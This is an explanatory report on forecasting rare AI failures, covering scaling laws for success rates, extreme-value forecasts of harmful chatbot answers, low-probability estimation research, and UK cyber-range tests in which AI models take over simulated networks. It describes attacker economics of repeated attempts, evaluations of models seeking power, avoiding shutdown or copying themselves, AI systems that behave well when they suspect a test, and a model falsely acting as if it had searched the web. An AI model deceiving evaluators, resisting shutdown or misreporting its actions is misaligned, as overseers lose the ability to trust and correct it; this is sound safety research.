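The law closely fit results on three tasks, HumanEval (programming problems from Chen and colleagues), Emoji Movie, and Date Understanding (questions about calendar dates). Some of the small models' success rates were around one in 100,000, and they rose steadily with model size. The researchers used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast that the largest model would succeed in 5.987% of HumanEval attempts, and the actual rate was 5.990%. That was the best of eight forecasts, and the worst was off by 21%. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short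 way, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

Two HumanEval problems show how different the curves can be.

| Parameters (billions) | Success rate on an easy problem | Success rate on a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 35% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 0.81% |

The unrounded rates are all whole multiples of 1/1,600, so the hard problem's last three figures look like 1, 3 and 13 successes in 1,600 attempts. Zero successes in 1,600 attempts is compatible with any p up to about 0.2%, so the zeros don't show that the smaller models lacked the ability.

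### Tasks that speed up

Hu and colleagues then tested models on eight tasks that require inferring an unusual rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five tasks, p grew faster and faster relative to the law, which the researchers called accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, leaving too few points to judge. Each task had only 20 questions, and several of the curves were uneven, but the accelerating curves still rose through intermediate values.

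A common explanation for sudden abilities is that they need several steps of reasoning. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the law, the success rate of the whole chain grows more slowly than the law, because the easy steps soon become reliable and the hardest one then limits the chain. They suggested instead that a model may contain several routes to an answer and that its success rate is roughly that of the best route.

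For example, suppose one route succeeds 0.09% of the time and improves slowly, while another succeeds twice in a billion attempts and improves quickly. Their growth rates could be such that both reach 0.6% after six doublings of model size. Extending the slow route's curve for another six doublings gives a forecast of 2.3%, but by then the fast route succeeds 25% of the time. Early measurements would have shown almost nothing of the fast route, because the slow one produced nearly all the successes.

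A formula with two such routes fitted the accelerating tasks well, but the researchers chose it after seeing the curves and describe their check of the hypothesis as superficial. The experiment shows that a smooth curve can still mislead a forecaster. It does not rule out real jumps between models, which could come from luck in training, as in the random-seed experiments of Zhao and colleagues, or from a new training method.

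### Rates of one in a billion

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, plain sampling needs about 1/p attempts per success, which becomes impractical even when p is still large enough to matter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One of its methods scores how close an output comes to the target and splits the rare event into levels. The chance of the event is the chance of reaching the first level, times the chance of getting from there to the second, and so on. Nine levels with a one-in-ten chance each give one in a billion, and measuring a one-in-ten chance takes only a few hundred samples.

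*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts sampling toward the unfinished answers that seem most likely to lead to the rare event, judging by signals inside the model. On safety-related tasks, it was more efficient and more reliable than plain sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts further techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where scientists have long had to estimate the odds of events that a simulation almost never produces.

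All these methods need a score or signal that shows which failures came close, but an attack may offer no such signal until the last step works. The methods also measure the success rate of an existing model, whereas a forecast requires an estimate for the next one.

Rare failures do not seem to become easier to forecast as models get larger. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 toxic user prompts to forecast the risk of a bad first word on the worst prompt in a much larger set. At the set size where each model's forecasts did worst, the true risk was typically 55 times the forecast for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, 5 times for the 1-billion-parameter model and 246 times for the 27-billion-parameter model. Over many attempts, underestimating p, the chance of success per attempt, by a factor of 58 is enough to mistake a 95% chance of at least one success for a 5%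 chance.

### One law for compute and attempts

Hu and colleagues measured p for a single attempt. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, put training compute C and the number of attempts k into one formula for the pass rate Q on a set of problems:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ (ln C)(ln k)

With k = 1, the formula reduces to Hu and colleagues' law with compute in place of size. For any fixed C, it is the power law in k that Brown and colleagues noticed. The last term, which contains δ, makes the effect of k depend on C. Krajewski and colleagues found that the curve gets steeper as compute grows, so δ is negative and stronger models gain more from each doubling of the attempts. The Pythia models fit this pattern, since the largest had a higher exponent than the smallest. If δ were zero, using a better model would have the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed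 factor, which is the sideways shift that Brown and colleagues described.

The same term makes the pass rate Q rise faster with compute C when more attempts k are allowed. At a fixed k, −ln Q is proportional to C raised to the power α + δ ln k, which is negative and becomes more negative as k grows. Raising Q from 5% to 95% therefore takes a smaller increase in compute with many attempts than with one.

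The researchers' models had up to 17 billion parameters and trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to HumanEval results from training runs below 6 × 10^21 operations, with at most 32 attempts per problem. On the results they had held out, the forecasts missed by 2.8 percentage points on average, or 7.9% of the true value, compared with 1.1 points and 6.3% on the data used for the fit. For LBPP, a harder set of Python problems, they plotted predicted curves for repeated attempts but did not report the prediction errors. Their law for single attempts missed LBPP scores by 13% on average and HumanEval scores by 5%.

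Applying this formula directly to today's agents would be a mistake. The largest runs in the study used about 4 × 10^22 operations, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26, some 12,000 times as many. Krajewski and colleagues tested models straight after their initial training on text, and they warn that later stages, such as training on human preferences, can change the curves. Skill also depends on the training data. When they trained models only on general web text, which contained little code or mathematics, scores on programming and mathematics fell to the level of chance.

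The formula has the least support where p is tiny. Forecasts were fragile below a minimum amount of compute, which varied by task. The researchers also excluded runs that scored within five percentage points of chance from the single-attempt forecasts because those runs were too noisy. An agent's attempts also differ from repeated tries at a short program. Kazdan and colleagues note that assuming the same p for every attempt rules out methods that learn from earlier failures, such as repairing code after an error message or adapting a trick that a chatbot has just refused. An attacker's later attempts may therefore be better than the first.

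### From success rates to model generations

There is no reliable law for frontier agents, but we can still calculate the effect of different growth rates in p. If each model generation multiplies p by a factor g, the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to 95% in ln 58 / ln g generations, because that rise requires p to grow 58-fold. Multiplying the number of attempts by m makes the rise happen ln m / ln g generations earlier.

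| Growth in p per generation | Generations from a 5% to a 95% chance | Generations gained by a hundred times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 48 |
| Doubling | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Tenfold | 1.8 | 2 |
| Hundredfold | 0.9 | 1 |

The faster p grows, the sharper the threshold. Developers who notice that the chance has reached 5% have dozens of generations to respond if p grows by 10% per generation, which is too gradual to call a threshold, but fewer than two if p grows tenfold per generation.

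The two HumanEval problems give a rough idea of real growth rates. In this series, tripling the model's size meant using about nine times the training compute. On the easy problem, this multiplied p by 14 when p started at 0.4%, but by only 2.2 when it started at 36%. On the hard problem, p rose 13-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a ninefold increase corresponds to about 16 or 17 months of growth. The evidence is thin, with only two problems and a few successes, but it is consistent with the law that p grows fastest when it is small.

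The law implies that each generation shrinks −ln p by a constant factor. If −ln p shrinks by a fifth, a p of one in ten billion rises a hundredfold in one generation, to one in a hundred million, whereas a p of 50% rises only to 57%. An attacker with a million attempts becomes dangerous at a very low p, where growth is fast. The next table applies the law to one task with independent attempts.

| Attempts | p at which the chance of at least one success is 50% | Growth of p in one generation from there | Generations from a 5% to a 95% chance |
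|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.15 times | 18 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.7 times | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 4.3 times | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007% | 17 times | 1.2 |

A faster or slower rate of improvement would change all the figures in the last column in the same proportion. So if the law holds, many attempts make the threshold earlier and sharper, rather than smoothing it away. But the law may well fail for a given attack. Hu and colleagues checked it only with small models on three kinds of task, at rates down to about one in 100,000. Their theorem implies that an attack with many unequal steps would improve more slowly than the law predicts, and a hidden second route could make it improve faster.

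### Growth in the number of attempts

The supply of attempts is also growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing capacity rose only 2.6 times. A chip's speed at running models can improve much more than the number of calculations it does per second (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI expects the pace of growth to slow.

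In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents could run at once. They used projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need to work out how many chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The hardware produced over about two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the most capable models of October 2026, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper Chinese model. Delays in building data centres could hold back some of this capacity.

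If attempts at some harmful task grew 4.6 times a year and the success rate per attempt, p, did not change, the chance of at least one success would go from 5% to 95% in 2.7 years. With p growing by 10% a year it would take 2.5 years, and with p growing tenfold a year about 13 months. So when the number of attempts grows this fast, the chance of at least one success can rise quickly even if skill improves slowly.

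Falling prices have the same effect for an attacker with a fixed budget. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If p stays the same at that level, the attacker's chance of at least one success would rise from 5% to 95% in 22 months at the slowest rate and in seven months at the fastest. The fastest declines shouldn't be expected to last.

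These figures are based on the assumption that attempts at a particular harm grow at the same rate as total capacity, but nobody has measured whether they do. Most agents write code or answer questions. Each attempt may also use more computing as agents work for longer, which would make the number of attempts grow more slowly than capacity.

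## Rare harmful answers across millions of chatbot queries

Testers usually try hundreds or thousands of queries before a company releases a chatbot, but a popular chatbot answers billions a day after release. If one answer in a million is harmful, a test of a thousand answers has a 99.9% chance of finding none, while a chatbot that answers a million queries a day gives one harmful answer a day on average. Every query counts as an attempt here, whether or not the user wants a harmful answer.

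### How risky a single query is

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its forecasts on the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 9,999 times and answer it once. Testers who see a single refusal can't tell whether the model would refuse that query every time.

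In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Repeated attempts to get answers that a model normally refuses to give thus follow the same pattern as repeated attempts at programming problems.

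Jones and colleagues used elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk for a set of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, so it counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

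aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the n queries, so this is the at-least-one formula for attempts with unequal chances.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss the one query in 100,000 that matters most after release. Jones and colleagues estimate how risky that query is from the riskiest queries in the test. They convert each query's probability p of eliciting a harmful answer into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, and then rank the queries by score. In a test of 1,000, one query in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top query, one in 500 at least as high as the second, and so on.

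The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, these largest values follow one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel family, for which the share of queries above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. The score that one query in n exceeds then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n. In terms of probabilities, the line becomes:

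−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−s)

One query in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), and the fit determines c and s. The formula has the same form as Hu and colleagues' law for larger models, with the number of queries in place of model size.

In the following made-up case, a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows and the formula supplies the rest.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability that they exceed | Basis |
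|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each row has a third fewer zeros than the one before, going from nine to six to four and so on. Nothing in the test looks dangerous, but the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about once every 60 times it is asked.

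### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which lack the training that turns a model into an assistant. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made the same forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores in each sample rather than a line to the top ten.

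Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compared other estimation methods and found that those that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily.

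| What the researchers forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

A factor of 50 would matter a great deal near a threshold. But the true values spanned tens of orders of magnitude, and whether a probability is 10^−30 or 10^−28 makes no practical difference.

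Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling answers. A model can word the same information in many other ways, so this figure understates the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that signaled harmful information. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 17 percentage points on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

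The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, and the method's average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no tested instruction has made the model prefer the bad option, but in those cases the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the bell curve. A model's multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

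Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is at depth from measurements near the surface. The prediction works only if the pattern continues further down. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, and a kind of query too rare to appear in the test could make the forecast wrong, just as a hidden second route to an answer can make forecasts for larger models wrong. Extreme value theory also produced the forecasts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that fell far short of the true risk.

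### A few queries carry most of the risk

If the curve in the made-up case holds for all queries, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in ten million. The riskiest 0.01% of queries account for 92% of that average, and the riskiest 0.001% account for 63%. A developer who could recognise and block the riskiest hundred or so in a million queries would therefore remove most of the risk.

If a chatbot answers a million queries once each, there is a 12% chance that at least one answer is harmful. With ten million queries the chance is 74%, although even the query most likely to produce a harmful answer would typically do so only about once in 15 tries. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high when no single query had a high probability of producing a harmful answer.

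Each query is a new draw from the same population, so the chance of at least one harmful answer follows the ordinary at-least-one formula, with the average elicitation probability as p and the number of queries as N. This chance rises from 5% at about 390,000 queries to 95% at about 23 million, which is the usual factor of 58. Variety among the queries does not make the rise more gradual, although variety among problems does make pass@k climb slowly when the set of problems is fixed. N includes only queries of the kind tested, such as requests for dangerous information, and these may be a small part of the billions that a chatbot answers each day.

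### When users differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that each kind of query is as common after release as in the test. They did not study people who change their queries in response to the model's answers. Suppose such people made the riskiest 0.01% of queries ten times as common. In the made-up case, the chance of a harmful answer in a million queries would rise from 12% to 71% with no change to the model. A wording that gets a harmful answer can also spread from one user to thousands, which makes harmful answers cluster.

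When Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase each harmful query 25 times, without any attempt at trickery, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. They could still forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, but they had split the rephrased queries at random, so the unseen queries came from the same distribution as those used for the forecast. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten other models give extremely long answers. The results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, so a rate measured on one population of queries may be wrong for another.

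OpenAI has checked such forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier chatbot, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the actual rate was 35.2.

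Most of that error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues warn that such changes may matter more when a new model can do things its predecessor could not, because users will then ask for new things. Their method is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

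### Estimating a risk that no test has triggered

Some failures may be so rare that testers never find a query that triggers them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating their probability anyway. It defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. The usual defence is to search for inputs that cause such behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. But users may find inputs the testers missed, attackers may search harder than the testers, and an AI system may behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

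Researchers call the general problem low-probability estimation. An input x comes from a distribution D, a model M produces the output M(x), and a detector C returns 1 if the output is catastrophic. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that plain sampling can't in practice distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

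One remedy is to sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues did this with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But researchers still have to see harmful answers from the altered model. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability from the network's structure instead. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10^−18. Direct sampling would need about 10^18 samples.

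But if a shared cause made all three conditions hold together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The Center therefore wants methods that detect such links inside the network.

Even a rough estimate could expose an AI system that only pretends to be harmless. Such a system might occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. This might happen too rarely for testers to see, but far more often than a harmless system would cause a catastrophe by accident. The estimate wouldn't expose a system that waits for an event the testers can't foresee or imitate.

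At first, sampling from altered distributions beat the Center's methods. In 2025 the Center narrowed its goal to matching or beating random sampling with methods that reason from a network's structure. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method summarises the activity in each layer by its averages, correlations and similar statistics, and calculates how these change from layer to layer. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Random sampling with the same amount of computing is less accurate than guessing zero.

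However, chatbots are trained networks, and training creates structure that random weights lack. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's status report, says that the Center does not yet fully understand how to find such structure and use it in an estimate for any non-trivial example. The Center has also spent little time on real-world inputs, such as the queries people send to chatbots. Developers therefore can't yet use the approach to estimate how likely a chatbot is to cause a catastrophe.

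### From a harmful answer to actual harm

A harmful answer usually leads to harm only if someone has the skill, materials and intent to act on it. If one harmful answer in a thousand led to serious harm, independently of the others, the average chance of serious harm per query would be a thousand times lower than that of a harmful answer. In the made-up case, the chance of serious harm would reach 5% at about 390 million queries instead of 390,000. The extra step would raise the threshold without widening it relative to the number of queries.

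The harm from bad medical advice and help with fraud mostly adds up one answer at a time, but a single user can pass dangerous instructions on to any number of others. The first answer that reveals something not already public may therefore matter more than the next thousand, and fixing the chatbot later cannot take it back. An AI agent that controls software or equipment can also cause harm directly, without a user deciding to act on its answer.

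## Repeated break-ins to simulated networks and searches for software flaws

An AI agent could cause harm directly by breaking into a computer network. Researchers measure how often AI models succeed at this by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from three cyber ranges.

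### Two networks without defenders

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI left a route for it to find. AISI stopped each attempt once the model had read and written a total of 100 million tokens of text.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average but never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in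 3 of 10.

The April version of Mythos Preview never succeeded on "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that includes the kind of systems that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the office part of the network. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

Progress on The Last Ones looks gradual because both the average number of steps and the number of full takeovers rose in stages. The change on Cooling Tower looks more abrupt because it happened between two versions of one model, but the counts are too small to establish how abrupt it was.

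### What ten attempts can show

If p, the chance of success per attempt, is 26%, ten independent attempts will all fail 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore rule out only values of p above about 26%, with a 5% chance of error. The table applies the same 5% standard to other numbers of attempts.

| Successes in ten attempts | Values of p that fit | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts |
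|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 26% | 0 to 95% |
| 3 | 9% to 61% | 60% to nearly 100% |
| 6 | 30% to 85% | 97% to nearly 100% |

If p is exactly the observed 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 97%. An attacker who needs only one success and can make ten attempts would therefore gain little from the later version of Mythos Preview, although it succeeded twice as often. That doubling may be partly luck. If the two versions were equally skilled and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the later version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time.

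The ranges for zero and three successes overlap. The chance of success on Cooling Tower may therefore have risen from almost nothing to 30%, or only from 15% to 20%.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a step the model can't do would make them all fail. Suppose all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt. A model that completed 16 steps on average would then finish about 22% of the time, and ten attempts would all fail only 9% of the time. Opus 4.6's ten failures are therefore weak evidence that a few hard steps kept stopping it.

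AISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or difficulty carrying out a long plan.

### From none to all on a harder network

AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard security practices. It contains no deliberately planted attack route. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

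GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run was lost to an unrelated fault. By the 5% standard, the chance of success per attempt on this network is at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and at least 76% for GPT-6 Astra.

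This is the most abrupt change in AISI's range results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Nobody knows how large the change was, because complete failure is compatible with many values of p. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, its failures would fit any p up to 22%. If p were 22%, ten more attempts would have had a 92% chance of at least one success, and the rise to the newer models might be less than fourfold. If p were one in a million, the rise would be so steep that even a million attempts would have brought the danger forward by only about one model generation. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

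Tests of separate skills showed a much smaller difference between the models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% success on individual network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. A chain of thirty independent tasks succeeds less than 1% of the time if each task has an 85% chance of success, 16% of the time at 94%, and 86% of the time at 99.5%. Small improvements in each skill could therefore take a model from almost always failing at a long attack to usually succeeding.

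AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This suggests that something else changed too. The change resembles the hidden second route described by Hu and colleagues, a way of solving a task that contributes almost nothing until it suddenly matters. The two explanations could both be true, and the published counts can't separate them.

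Once a model succeeds every time, further improvement shows up as faster, cheaper takeovers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) cites medians from AISI's technical report of 42.6 hours and $429 per takeover for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest of the twelve runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

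All 23 successes were on the same network, so they are strong evidence about Zero Energy but weak evidence about other networks. Every attempt on a given network depends on whether that network has a usable route. If a company's network has none, a thousand attempts on it will fail, and if it has one like Zero Energy's, the first attempt will probably succeed.

### Longer attempts or more attempts

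An attacker can use the same amount of computing power for one long attempt or several short ones. In a long attempt, the model can notice a mistake, go back and build on what it has learned. Starting over loses that progress but also discards any bad plan the model was following.

Longer attempts succeed more often, but with diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on a collection of smaller hacking tasks. Going from 1 to 2 million tokens therefore added about as much as going from 25 to 50 million. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

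AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If the rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens between those points, each doubling of tokens adds 5.4 percentage points. The next table extends this trend slightly below 2 million tokens and shows several ways to use 50 million. It assumes that attempts are independent, that every task has the same chance of success, and that each attempt uses its whole token budget.

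| Tokens per attempt | Number of attempts | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success | Average tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 40 | 1.3% | 42% | 93 million |
| 2.5 million | 20 | 6.7% | 75% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 5 | 17.5% | 62% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 1 | 30% | 30% | 167 million |

Twenty short attempts do better than one long one here, but forty very short ones do worse than twenty. Real tasks differ in length, though, and short attempts at a long task may never succeed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an attacker who split a 100-million-token attempt into five of 20 million would have gained nothing.

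Tasks that take a skilled person longer also require more tokens. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and more attempts can help only if the budget is large enough for a single attempt to finish.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on tasks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the compute budget helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model's changes to its environment persist, such as writing software on a computer. The paper didn't make this comparison on the cyber ranges, but starting again on a half-explored network also throws work away.

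Newer models can make better use of a large token budget. All ten models that AISI tested on smaller hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the April version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. The later version had levelled off at a high average number of steps, though below the full 32. For that model, starting a new attempt may be a better use of further tokens than extending the current one.

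AISI's standard measure of progress makes little allowance for long or repeated attempts. It estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time using 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. With 50 million tokens, the estimate for the best models rises from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper. An attacker who can try many times also does not need to succeed 80% of the time.

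McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky successes. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would meet that standard about 2% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

### The cost of one success

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If attempts cost $10 each and one in twenty succeeds, the cost per success is $200.

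As the token budget per attempt grows, the average number of tokens used per success first falls and then rises. With a very small budget, nearly every attempt ends before it can succeed, so most tokens go to failed attempts. With a very large budget, the attacker keeps using tokens on attempts long after a fatal error. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their harder tasks. In the example above, the minimum is about 37 million tokens per success, at a budget of about 3 million tokens per attempt. For a single long task, the minimum is at a higher budget, because no attempt can succeed until the budget is large enough for the task.

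A tester who wants to know what a model can do should keep raising the budget after the cost per success has passed its minimum on this curve, since the model may complete some tasks only in long attempts. An attacker with many similar targets would stay near the minimum, but one who wants a particular target might spend far more.

Each attempt costs little. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts on the smaller tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A full 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable Chinese model. At $85 per attempt, each success costs an average of $283 if a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and $142 if it succeeds in 6 of 10.

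A cheap model saves money only on tasks it can do. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make 71 attempts on The Last Ones with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Opus attempt, but it got less far on average than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 71 attempts are good value if the model's p is even a few per cent, but not if it always fails at the same step.

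### A thousand searches for one flaw

Repeated attempts are even better suited to finding unknown software flaws than to attacking a network. A searcher can work on a private copy of the program, where failures alert nobody, and can often confirm a flaw automatically. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such searches at Anthropic.

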